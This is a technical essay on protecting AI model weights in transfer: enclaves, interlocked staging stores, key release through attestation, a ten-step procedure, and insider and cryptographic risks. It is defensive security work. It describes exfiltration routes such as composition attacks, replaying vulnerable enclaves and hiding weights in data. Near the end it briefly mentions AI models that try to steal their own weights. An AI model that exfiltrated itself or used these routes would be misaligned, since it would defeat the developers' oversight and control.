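The condition h(y) ≤ L can also be met by raising L and leaving the file alone. When two spacecraft at the same pressure dock, the crew only has to confirm that the pressures match before opening the hatches. Likewise, if a developer protected the destination as strongly as the enclave, the weights could move between them unchanged.

The SL5 draft allows an organisation to have several weight enclaves in different buildings, all under the same rules, and to run its models inside any of them. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times. Every entrance has a vestibule with interlocked doors. Only software that the organisation has tested and signed may run. Metal enclosures around the racks must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, so that nobody outside can pick up useful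 signals. No network connects the enclaves directly.

This reply is sound, but it equalises only the two sides. The weights themselves are as dangerous on arrival as they were at the start. The chamber's job is then more like reading the pressure gauge at a hatch than running the pump, because it holds the file until the sender has good evidence of the destination's condition, such as a signed statement from its chips.

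It also works better for a developer's internal use than for serving the public. A site that handles requests from millions of customers can't be isolated from the public as the draft's SL5 network is, however well the developer guards the building.

Each extra site also adds risk. If the chance of theft from any one site in a year is p, and thefts at different sites are independent, the chance that at least one of k sites loses the weights is:

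1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, a single enclave has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year. If 20 equally secure sites hold the same weights and thefts are independent, the chance that at least one site loses them is 18%. Sites built to the same design probably share some flaws, so thefts would tend to happen together and the true figure would lie between 1% and 18%.

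## Copies that stay behind and keys that can be counted

Unlike an astronaut who leaves through the crew lock, a file sent through a staging store remains in both the store and the enclave. Each release therefore adds copies that somebody has to guard or delete.

### How many copies a release creates

Suppose a developer sends a model from one enclave to s serving sites, each through its own staging store. The weights then exist in 1 + s places if staff delete every staging copy afterward, and in up to 1 + 2s places if they delete none. With 20 sites, that is 21 places with deletion and up to 41 without it.

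If each place has an independent 1% risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 19% for 21 places and 34% for 41. A staging store that nobody has looked at since the last release may well be easier to rob than a serving site, which would raise the 34% figure.

Both counts leave out backups and caches. A serving machine often keeps the file on a local disk to restart quickly, and a storage service may keep several copies of each file on different disks. Old releases also pile up. A developer who makes ten releases a year to 20 sites and never clears the staging stores adds 200 forgotten copies a year.

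Deleting the staging copies helps because a copy that exists for a day gives a thief 1/365 of the time that a copy kept for a year does. But a thief needs only enough time to read the file, which can be under half an hour on a fast link.

### What deletion leaves on the disk

Deleting a file usually removes only the record of its location. The contents stay on the disk until the computer overwrites them, and ordinary software can often recover them before then. Engineers call such leftovers *data remanence*.

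Flash drives make the problem worse. A controller inside the drive spreads writes over all the memory cells so that none wears out early. When a program overwrites a file with zeros, the controller usually puts the zeros in fresh cells and leaves the old contents where they were until it needs the space.

The July draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so staff have to decide whom they are defending against before they can call a disk clean. The guidelines have three grades: clearing prevents recovery with ordinary software, purging prevents recovery in a laboratory, and destroying makes the disk unusable. A developer defending against SL5 attackers would be wise to destroy the disk after each transfer, which costs almost nothing compared with training the model.

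The final version (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced guidelines from 2014. According to NIST (2025), it drops most of the old instructions for particular techniques and refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, to specifications from the US National Security Agency (NSA), or to a standard their own organisation has approved. But it includes more guidance on *cryptographic erase*, in which the owner keeps only encrypted data on the disk and erases it by destroying the key.

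Cryptographic erase suits a staging store. Destroying a 32-byte key takes an instant, while overwriting 2 terabytes can take hours. Destroying the key also makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. But this works only if nobody has another copy of the key. The new guidelines advise on when an owner may rely on keys managed outside the device.

### Proving that a memory is empty

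An intruder who controls the staging store could make it falsely report that it had wiped itself. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposes a way to check such a report without special security hardware. The method was designed for cheap devices with small memories, such as sensors.

In the simplest version, the checker sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory and then asks for it back. Nobody can compress random data, so a device that kept 100 bits of its old contents has no room for 100 bits of the new data. Its chance of guessing them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. To save traffic, the device can return a short code that depends on every bit it received. The device needs only a small read-only memory to hold the program that computes this code.

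*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes two benefits of proving that a device's memory has been erased when the device changes hands. The old owner knows that the data is gone, and the new owner knows that no malicious program remains in memory. A staging store in effect changes hands twice in every cycle, so requiring this proof before each connection would give an enclave both benefits.

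The proof assumes that the checker knows how much memory the device has. That is reasonable for a sensor but less so for a storage server, where an intruder might have added a drive. The device could also falsely pass the check by forwarding the data to a larger machine that works out the answer. Researchers have since designed versions that time each reply, so that an answer from a distant machine would arrive too late. The exclusion rule would also help, because a store connected only to the enclave during the check can't reach an outside machine.

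Filling 2 terabytes with random data takes as long as sending the model, so a proof after each delivery would roughly double the traffic. Even a perfect proof covers only what one device holds at the time of the test. If an intruder copied the weights from the store at noon, the store can still pass a valid test at one o'clock.

### Why a theft leaves no gap in the inventory

Inspectors of nuclear material have an advantage that guards of weights lack. For each period they compare what a plant should have with what it does have:

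missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should end with 90. If inspectors find only 82, the missing 8 kilograms are roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms within the measurement error, but a large enough theft has to show up.

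A thief who copies weights changes none of the four terms. The enclave still has its one copy after the theft. An audit of the developer's own machines can find copies that staff made without permission, but it can't find a copy on a machine the developer doesn't know about.

The developer can apply the same arithmetic to outgoing data instead of stored data, by subtracting the amount it approved from the amount that left. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this kind of bandwidth accounting in their draft SL5 standard, alongside the hardware cap. An unexplained 250 gigabytes would stand out. The method fails if the thief hides the weights in approved traffic or avoids the monitored link, for instance by carrying out a disk.

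Quantum physics allows an exception in theory, known as *certified deletion*. A sender encodes a message in the states of particles such as photons, which nobody can copy perfectly. The recipient can either keep the particles to decode the message later or measure them in a way that destroys it. That measurement produces a result that the sender can check, and a recipient who passes the check can no longer read the message, even with the decryption key. This doesn't help with an ordinary file, whose bits anyone can read and copy without disturbing them. Today's chips also compute with ordinary bits, so the weights would become copyable again as soon as someone ran the model.

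### Putting the interlock on the key

The best reply to all this is that copies don't matter if nobody can read them. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave the enclave and lets the encrypted file travel by any convenient route. The airlock then handles only the key, which is 32 bytes long for a common type of cipher. Staff have to track that key instead of every copy of a huge file.

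Confidential computing already uses a form of this idea. It processes data inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. Even the operating system can't read the environment's memory, and the hardware disables the tools programmers normally use to inspect a running program.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running models this way. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.) NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar one for models that run on somebody else's machines. Both depend on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and of the software it is running. Put together, the designs work like this:

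1. Inside the enclave, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key that stays in a key service.
2. Staff copy the encrypted weights to ordinary storage at the serving site.
3. A machine at the site starts a trusted execution environment. The hardware measures each piece of software as it loads, which means computing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
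4. The environment creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurements and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. In NVIDIA's design, a separate attestation service does this and can pass the evidence about a chip to a service run by the chip's maker.
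6. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the environment with the matching private key can open it.
7. The environment decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts the model.

Steps 5 and 6, the key release, perform an airlock's holding function because the key stays where it is until the destination has provided evidence of its condition.

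Neither design includes an interlock, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic come close. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. A developer could add the exclusion rule by connecting the service to the enclave to receive a new key, disconnecting it, and only then connecting it to the serving site.

The rule works much better on keys than on weights, because the chamber can be tiny. If the key service can send at most one kilobyte per release and makes 100 releases a day, a thief would need more than 6,800 years to send a 250-gigabyte model through it. The limit doesn't protect the key itself, which fits into a single release, so the key's safety depends entirely on the check.

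The encrypted file still has to leave the enclave by a faster route, which a thief inside could also try to use. Well-encrypted data looks random, so if the thief encrypted a stolen checkpoint with their own key, no filter could distinguish it from the approved release by its contents. To guard against this, the developer can place a device at the enclave's exit that encrypts everything passing through it with a key that no one inside can read. A stolen checkpoint would then also come out under the developer's key, and the thief could not open it.

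### Keys that stay inside a chip

An ordinary key is a 32-byte file, so it is easier to steal than any model. Engineers therefore keep important keys in hardware that has no command for reading them out. Other programs can send the hardware data to decrypt or sign, and it returns only the result. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic put it, a thief then needs permission to use the key instead of knowledge of it.

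The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require such a store inside every AI accelerator in a weight enclave. An accelerator is a chip that does the heavy arithmetic of a model, and the main computer that controls it could not reach the store, even with full administrative rights. The manufacturer would also build an identity key into each chip, for example by burning tiny fuses, so that the chip could prove its identity to a remote party. The chip would accept only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer had signed, because altered firmware could switch off all the other protections. If the chip detected tampering, it might erase its secrets.

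A key that can't leave its chip resembles the single key of a trapped-key interlock, which is safe only while nobody has a duplicate. The chip's key may be harder to duplicate, because a thief has to break the hardware to copy it, while a locksmith can copy a metal key from an impression.

But the resemblance holds only for the wrapping key. A key-storage chip would be far too slow to decrypt terabytes of weights, so in the seven steps above the chip unwraps the data key and sends it to the serving machine. From then on, the data key is in the memory of every environment that has received it. If 1,000 machines start the model, the key service releases the data key 1,000 times.

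No one can make a machine give back a digital key, because it may still have a copy after sending the key back. By contrast, a worker who wants to restore power to a kiln has to return the physical key to the switch, and then no longer has it. The developer can set the key service not to release the digital key again, and can require an attested program that erases the key on shutdown. The developer then relies on that program to work and on the chip's attestation that nobody has changed it.

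The developer can still count how many times the key is released. The key service can log each release, including which machine requested the key, what software it was running and when. Nobody can make a similar list of copies of the encrypted file, because an intruder can copy it without contacting any service. If the log shows 1,001 releases and the developer started 1,000 machines, at least one release is unaccounted for. Comparing those two numbers is closer to the nuclear inspectors' method than anything possible with the weights themselves.

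Backups usually undermine the assumption that a key has no duplicates. A company that encrypts its only copy of some records has to keep a spare key, because losing the key would mean losing the records. An enclave that releases a model still has the original, so it can make a new data key for each site and each release and keep no spare. If a key is lost, staff encrypt the weights again and resend them. Once a site retires the model, destroying its key makes the encrypted copies in the site's staging store, disks and backups unreadable, provided the machines that received the key have erased it too.

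Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend limited reuse of keys for another reason. Ciphers limit how much data one key can safely encrypt, and model weights are unusually large. AES-GCM, a common method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as one message, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 30 messages.

The key service can run in one of three places, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic find a drawback in each:

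| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the developer's account with the cloud company that hosts the model | The cloud company's service may already know how to check attestations | Whoever takes over the account or the cloud company can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| On a machine the developer owns | The cloud company has no control over it | The developer has to build it securely, check attestations correctly and protect the connection to it |
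| Inside the trusted execution environment | The key never leaves protected hardware | Some environments have nowhere private to keep the key through a restart |

They read RAND's 2024 report as requiring the third arrangement for models at SL4 and SL5. A developer can combine this arrangement with a transfer by having the site's hardware create a key pair and send only the public key to the enclave. The enclave encrypts the data key with the public key, and only the site's hardware can decrypt it. This requires the enclave to accept a message from outside, but the message is short enough to inspect thoroughly.

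### What happens after the weights are decrypted

Encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the computation needs full access to the weights, the inputs and the outputs. *Homomorphic encryption*, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would in principle remove that need, but in 2025 they judged it not mature enough for large models.

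So the weights are readable in at least 1 + s places while all the sites are running the model. Encryption takes the staging stores, backups and caches off the list, which removes at least 20 places when there are 20 sites. The enclave and the serving sites remain, and the serving sites were already the weaker part.

Inside a serving site, the protection is only as good as the program in the trusted environment. That program has to read requests from strangers, and a bug in how it reads them could let an attacker take control of it and send the weights out. Attestation would not reveal the problem, because it shows that the machine started the approved program, and that program contains the bug.

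After engineers fix such a bug, the old version remains dangerous. An attacker who controls a serving machine could start the old program, obtain the key with a valid attestation, and use the known flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Staff can defend against it by removing each retired version from the list of approved measurements, but they have to remember to do it every time.

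An attacker could also tamper with the program before anyone measures it, for example by infecting the computer that builds it. Staff may then approve the measurement of a program that already contains a back door. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which separate teams compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. This catches an infection on one team's computer, but not a flaw in the source code they share.

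People are another weak point. Anyone who is allowed to edit the rules for releasing the key can decrypt the weights, whatever the hardware does, so choosing who approves a release matters as much as choosing the chip. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers its design doesn't cover, along with faulty model-running software, *side channels* (clues such as timing or power use that reveal what a chip is doing) and physical attack.

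That leaves out much of what a state might try. An intelligence agency could recruit an administrator or get a technician with a probe into a data centre. But the design makes it much harder for a cloud company's employee to read a model's weights from the server's memory, and a criminal who stole a disk could not read its contents. The design therefore protects best against the attackers at SL3 and some of those at SL4.

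Thiergart and colleagues found that the accelerators on sale in early 2026 fell short of SL5 in three ways. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depended on a trusted environment in the machine's main processor, so an attacker who broke that processor's protection could undermine the accelerator's too. The vendors' security claims excluded physical attacks. The chips also had nothing to prevent *composition attacks*, in which an attacker who controls the main computer runs individually permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights.

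The third gap limits what attestation can prove. Every piece of code in a composition attack has a valid signature, but the pieces can leak data when combined. The draft mentions two possible solutions. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, leaves the main processor out of the trusted part and has the accelerator's firmware check the order of the tasks. Alternatively, a developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak anything, alone or together. That wouldn't need the vendor's help, but it would make the developer's software more complicated.

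Large models also run on many accelerators at once, and the weights and intermediate results pass between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treated each accelerator as a single device and left the connections between devices out of their design. The SL5 draft would require accelerators to encrypt everything they send one another.

New hardware features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to press the chip makers early. They aim to make SL5 possible in 2028 or 2029, but list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

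### A stolen file and a later break

A developer who finds that someone has copied an encrypted release can destroy the key, but can't get the copy back. The thief may store it for years and wait for a way to decrypt it. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways it could succeed, including a later break-in at the key service, a mathematical advance against the cipher and a large quantum computer. Encrypting the weights again with a better cipher protects only the copies the developer still has.

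The ciphers involved fail in different ways. A symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, protects the weights themselves. Public-key cryptography, in which one key is public and the other private, usually protects the data key on its way to the serving site and also signs the attestation. Each would give a thief something different if it broke:

| What breaks | What a thief could do with old recordings | What an attacker could do from then on |
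|---|---|---|
| The cipher on the weights | Read any encrypted copy they had kept | Read any new copy that uses the same cipher |
| The encryption of the key in transit | Recover the data key if they had recorded its delivery, and open the matching file | Do the same with new deliveries |
| The signature on the attestation | Nothing | Forge a statement and ask the key service for a key |

The middle row deserves the most attention. A thief who has the file but did not record the key's delivery has to break the symmetric cipher or steal the key somewhere else. If the thief did record the delivery, they can also try to recover the key from that recording. An interlocked key service that connects only briefly, or a courier who carries the key in a hardware token, makes the delivery harder to record.

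These risks became less hypothetical in late 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. According to the news report *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies had said three days earlier that the discoveries affected some systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

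The announcement doesn't say that anyone can decrypt a stolen model. The two companies supported a faster move to the post-quantum standards because those rely on different mathematics, which suggests that the weaknesses are in the public-key methods being replaced. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes that move as a change of signatures and key-agreement methods, and treats symmetric ciphers separately. If that inference is right, recorded key deliveries are at risk, and a symmetrically encrypted file is at risk only if the delivery of its key was recorded too.

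Outsiders can't narrow it down much further. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, compared two readings of an NSA advisory published on 2 December. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took its list of algorithms as a sign that certain 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used public-key method, were broken or much weaker than thought. Hurst thought the public wording didn't settle the matter, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred the same alternatives.

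The post-quantum standards have also had a scare. In November 2026 Anthropic released results, including a new quantum attack, on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of those standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that against NIST's current lattice standards the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical. But the panel expected others to improve the attack. On 3 December, two days before the companies' joint announcement, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. The companies say that the lattice results and the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated, so NIST's confidence supports the replacement standards but is not evidence of how badly the older methods are damaged.

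Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using one of the company's models had found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds, depending on key length, and the attack works only on a version with fewer, so it affects no system in use. Cryptographers attack shortened versions to see how much security margin the full cipher has.

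The harm from a later break would depend on how quickly the weights lose their value. Let V be the number of years for which a model is worth stealing and T the number of years before someone can open the file. The encryption lasts long enough if T is greater than V. For a company that wants to copy a competitor's best model, V may be a year or two, since newer models soon overtake it. V may be much longer for someone who wants help with a pathogen, because a model that can give such help today will still be able to in ten years. Any personal data retained in the weights could stay sensitive for a lifetime.

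The panel's general advice would also suit key deliveries. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics. If a developer wraps the data key with two methods, one inside the other, a thief with a recording has to break both. The panel also wanted engineers to be able to replace a broken method quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones earlier.

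None of this protects the weights if someone recorded both the encrypted file and the key delivery before the change. A developer therefore has reason to guard encrypted weights almost as carefully as readable ones, and to delete the staging copies promptly even though nobody can open them yet.

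## A transfer procedure for weights, checkpoints and training data

A developer who combines the exclusion rule, the cap, the file check and the key release has to apply them in the right order. Releasing a key too early, or leaving a store full after a delivery, would defeat the other controls. As of December 2026, no published design appears to combine all four in the right order, or to send weights through a store that connects to only one side at a time.

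A few documented systems come close to an interlocked transfer procedure for weights. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes what happens in a Scottish research environment when a researcher wants to move a trained model between two closed projects. Staff treat the move as one request to take the model out and another to bring it in, but no interlock links the two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body must grant a key before anyone can use the weights outside authorised environments. Model locking controls access to the key, but not where the file is sent. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires interlocked doors, but only for people. A procedure for weights therefore has to combine parts that others have documented separately, and nobody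 has tested the whole.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft, published in March 2026, has the most detailed layout to build on. Its air-gapped network runs inside hardened rooms called Red Zones, where staff may not have wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Encrypted links can connect the network across several facilities, including offices. Traffic on each link passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

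The weights are stored in smaller weight enclaves within that network. Researchers can send requests and signed code into an enclave, but they can't program interactively inside it. Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and no network joins two enclaves directly. Transfers above the outbound cap have to travel on encrypted physical media, which satisfies the exclusion rule without any electronics. The draft lets each organisation decide how to protect the media in transit.

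Each organisation also decides which actions need approval from two people, focusing on those that involve the weights or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, the highest of the draft's five staff levels. The organisation rescreens custodians every 13 months, compared with every 18 months for the lowest level, and restricts what they may do after they leave.

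Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing dual authorisation with *split knowledge*, in which no single person holds a whole key. Adi Shamir published a standard method in 1979. To let any two of five custodians rebuild a key K, software picks a random number r and gives custodian number i the share:

sᵢ = K + i × r (mod p)

Here p is a prime number larger than any possible key. Two shares are enough to work out K. The first two, for example, give K = 2s₁ − s₂ (mod p). A single share reveals nothing about K, because for every possible K some value of r would have produced that share.

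### The briefcases at Los Alamos

One physical delivery of a leading model's weights is fairly well documented. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. Joshua Keating described the delivery in Vox in April 2026, in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer not connected to the wider internet. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, use the model from their desktop computers.

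The delivery achieved exclusion because a courier carried the weights by hand and OpenAI's systems needed no live connection to Venado. It also limited the possible loss from a robbery to what was in the briefcases.

Locks and guards protected the weights on the road, but an airlock also needs a check that can keep the second door shut. Neither Vox nor the laboratory mentions such a check, encryption, attestation or what happened to the drives afterward. OpenAI may have taken all of these precautions, since neither it nor the laboratory had much reason to publicise them.

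The laboratory raised the protection of the destination, but nobody appears to have equalised the weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado after the machine moved to a classified network. According to Vox, that move cut off some scientific projects, which is largely why the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one of them for less secret work.

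### Ten steps from the enclave to a serving site

For a finished model, the procedure uses two staging stores with a checker between them. The enclave can write only to the intake store, and the serving site can read only from the outgoing store. The checker compares files by their *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file.

| Step | What happens | What must be true before the next step |
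|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | A member of staff names the file's hash, the destination and a deadline | The model's test records show the same hash, and the destination is on a register of approved sites |
| 2. Two approvals | Two other people, at least one of them a custodian, sign the request | Both signatures are valid |
| 3. Encryption | A device at the enclave's exit hashes the file, encrypts it with a new data key and wraps that key for the destination's hardware | The hash matches the request, so the device signs the encrypted file |
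| 4. First connection closes | The enclave finishes writing to the intake store, and the interlock disconnects it | A sensor on the link confirms that it is off |
| 5. Hash and inventory check | With both connections off, the checker copies the signed file to the outgoing store | The signature is valid, and the outgoing store holds that file and nothing else |
| 6. Second connection opens | The destination collects the file, and the interlock disconnects it | The destination confirms the encrypted file's hash |
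| 7. Attestation | The destination's hardware signs a fresh statement of its identity and software | The statement matches the approved list |
| 8. Key release | The key service sends the wrapped data key | The number of releases matches the number approved |
| 9. Deletion | Staff erase both stores | Both stores pass an erasure check |
| 10. Log | Software compares the approvals, hashes, bytes sent and keys released | The records agree, so the interlock allows another cycle |

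Encryption makes every file look random, so in step 3 the exit device has to hash the file before encryption. If a thief submits a different file, the device does not sign, and the checker refuses to copy the result.

The checker needs a signature because an attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash stored beside it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) makes a similar argument against relying on plain checksums. It recommends verifying signatures at every boundary a model crosses and refusing to run unsigned files.

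The wrapped key stays in the key service until step 8. If it travelled with the weights, the destination could decrypt them before anyone had checked its software. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes the same sequence for selling models that run on customers' own devices, which load the weights without saving them to disk.

In the table, attestation comes after delivery because machines have to repeat it whenever they restart. A developer worried about thieves who store encrypted files to decrypt later could also run attestation before step 6, so that a site that fails never receives the file.

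Staff can't erase the staging copies by destroying the data key, because the serving site needs it. Instead, the stores can add a second layer of encryption with a separate key, and the checker can remove that layer as the destination collects the file. Staff can then make the copies in both stores unreadable by destroying the second key.

A 2-terabyte model must be written to the intake store, copied to the outgoing store and sent to the site. Each step takes about 27 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits a second, so the whole transfer would take about 80 minutes. Sending the model to 20 sites in turn would take nearly 27 hours if each site gets a separately encrypted file. Using the same encrypted file for all 20 would cut the total to about 10 hours, but a thief who gets the data key from one site could then open a copy taken from any of them.

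If the destination is another weight enclave, the SL5 draft's media rule would require staff to carry the outgoing store there instead of opening a second connection. The other steps stay the same.

### Checkpoints between training sites

A full 28-terabyte checkpoint would take more than six hours for each pass over the same link, and nearly 19 hours for all three passes. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour could therefore send at most about one a day this way.

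Human approval also has to change for checkpoints. Nobody knows a checkpoint's hash before the training software creates the checkpoint, and people who approve a file every day may stop reading the requests. Two custodians could approve a schedule, such as one checkpoint a day from a named run to a named site for 30 days. The training software would sign each file as it saves it, and the exit device would check that signature instead of an approved hash.

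This weakens the filter. A thief who controls the training software can get it to sign any file, and so could send out one file a day. The file would still be encrypted for the approved destination, so the thief would need an accomplice or a second break-in there to read it.

The receiving site also has reason to distrust the sender, because an intruder at the sending site could plant hidden behaviour in a checkpoint and pass it on. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* suggests binding each derived model cryptographically to the verified state of the one before it. Each checkpoint's record would then include the hash of its predecessor, so nobody could insert an unrelated file into the sequence. But the chain proves only where a checkpoint came from, so an intruder who altered the training itself would still produce a valid chain.

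Sending only the changes could reduce the traffic. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes that, for model updates, the distribution server subtract the old weights from the new ones in each named block of the model. This works best when fine-tuning leaves most blocks unchanged. If 5% of the blocks in a 2-terabyte model change, the update is about 100 gigabytes. Ordinary training adjusts nearly every weight, so the differences would be almost as large as the checkpoint unless software compressed them well. The receiving site should rebuild the full file and check its hash, because an error in one update would carry over into all the later ones.

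### Training data in each direction

For incoming training data, the procedure runs in reverse. The outside connection opens and closes first, software screens the data in the staging area, and then the enclave collects it. A 50-terabyte training set would take 11 hours per pass. The data doesn't need attestation or a released key, because much of it is public.

The inner door opens only if the data has passed screening. Thiergart and colleagues also propose that organisations record which version of the detection software screened each item, so that staff can rescan old data when the software improves significantly. A rescan might find poisoned data already in the training set, and the record would then show which models had been trained on it.

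The store also has to be wiped before the outside connection reopens. Otherwise a program in the enclave could write a message to the store while collecting the data, and an accomplice outside could read it on the next cycle. A data diode that only lets data flow from the store into the enclave would prevent this even if the wipe failed.

Outgoing training data is dangerous because a thief can hide weights in large files. If a thief could replace 1% of a 50-terabyte dataset with weights, it would carry 500 gigabytes of them, enough for two compressed copies of the 2-terabyte model. For data that came from outside, the enclave can record each file's hash on entry and release only files with a matching hash. A thief then can't add anything to the files, but could still encode a little information in the choice and order of the files released.

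This doesn't work for text that a model in the enclave wrote, since there is no earlier hash to compare. A thief could also use such *synthetic data* for distillation. The safest policy is to treat it like the weights, requiring two approvals and encrypting it for a destination as well protected as the enclave.

### A remote intruder

Suppose an intruder controls the serving site's network on the day of a release. A direct link would give them 27 minutes or more of live access to the enclave's end of the connection. With the staging stores, they can reach only the outgoing store, and only after the enclave has disconnected from it. They can copy the encrypted file but can't open it without the key, which goes only to approved hardware. The interlock and the key release each help against this intruder without relying on the other.

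The procedure protects less against an intruder who is already in the enclave. Swapping the approved file won't work, but the intruder can still hide pieces of the weights in routine outbound traffic, up to the cap. They could also alter the model before staff test it and record its hash. Unless the tests reveal the change, the altered file will pass every later step.

The exit device is an attractive target because an attacker who controls it can sign any file. Following the SL5 draft's rule for network links, a developer could put two exit devices from different suppliers in series and have the checker require both signatures, so the attacker would need a flaw in each device.

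### Insiders, alone and in pairs

One dishonest employee can make a false request but can't approve it. The weak points are the lists the checks depend on. An administrator who can add a site to the register, or a program to the list of approved software, could send a properly approved release to the wrong machine or let a hostile program receive the key. Changes to those lists therefore need two approvals as well.

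Insiders may also seek information that no file-transfer rule protects. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or attempting to use a device to intercept conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that someone found a recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, and that a second allegedly turned up in an unattended bag five days later. No plea has been reported, and the engineer is presumed innocent. OpenAI says nobody took any weights, source code or customer data, but a recorder in a room where staff plan a delivery could capture its date and route. The SL5 draft bans microphones from Red Zones, but an executive conference room may well lie outside one.

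Dual authorisation cannot stop two approvers who collude. NIST's catalogue of security controls suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Suppose software picks one approver at random from 4 custodians and the other from 16 other staff. If one person in each group is corrupt, a given request has a 1 in 64 chance of going to both, so a false request would almost certainly reach at least one honest approver.

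But the pair could wait for a genuine request. With 20 sites and ten releases a year, there are 200 transfers a year, and the chance that software picks both of them for the same transfer at least once is about 96%. They gain little if they can approve only a tested file for a site already on the register, but if they can also add a destination, they can send the model to themselves. Different people should therefore control the register, so that a theft needs at least four conspirators instead of two.

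Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can keep out a determined state's recruits, and they leave open whether developers will need government help. They also count AI models that try to steal their own weights as insiders, although the draft has no measures specific to such models yet. A model that could approve requests or operate the checker would weaken the two-person rule, so both approvers should be people.

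### Mistakes by honest staff

If the request is correct, an operator who picks the wrong file is easy to stop because the hashes won't match. A request that names the wrong version, such as a checkpoint from before safety training, is harder to catch because two busy approvers might both sign it. Step 1 therefore compares the hash with the model's test records.

If an operator chooses the wrong site from the register, the model goes to a site that meets the security conditions but shouldn't have it. The approvers have to catch that error, which would be easier if the request showed the site's name rather than a string of digits.

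The most likely mistake is probably forgetting to delete a staging copy. The procedure guards against this by keeping the enclave disconnected until both stores pass the erasure check, so the person who forgot has to fix it before the next release. Likewise, if the interlock's sensor can't confirm that one link is off, the other should stay off, even though a broken sensor would then delay a release.

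### Theft after arrival

The ten steps do little to protect the weights after the serving site has decrypted them. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to an accelerator can use a hardware probe to read the weights from its memory, even on chips with confidential computing. Software normally stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. CloakLM splits up and rearranges the blocks to make the weights harder to reassemble from a copy of the raw memory.

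Weights may be easier to obtain through people with legitimate access. In *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish use two leaks to argue for stricter working practices. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company had shared it with approved researchers. A model with 70 billion weights leaked from the French company Mistral in January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. The interlocks and approvals would not have stopped either leak, because the recipients were allowed to have the files. Releasing keys only to attested hardware might have helped, since the recipients could have run the models without holding a readable file.

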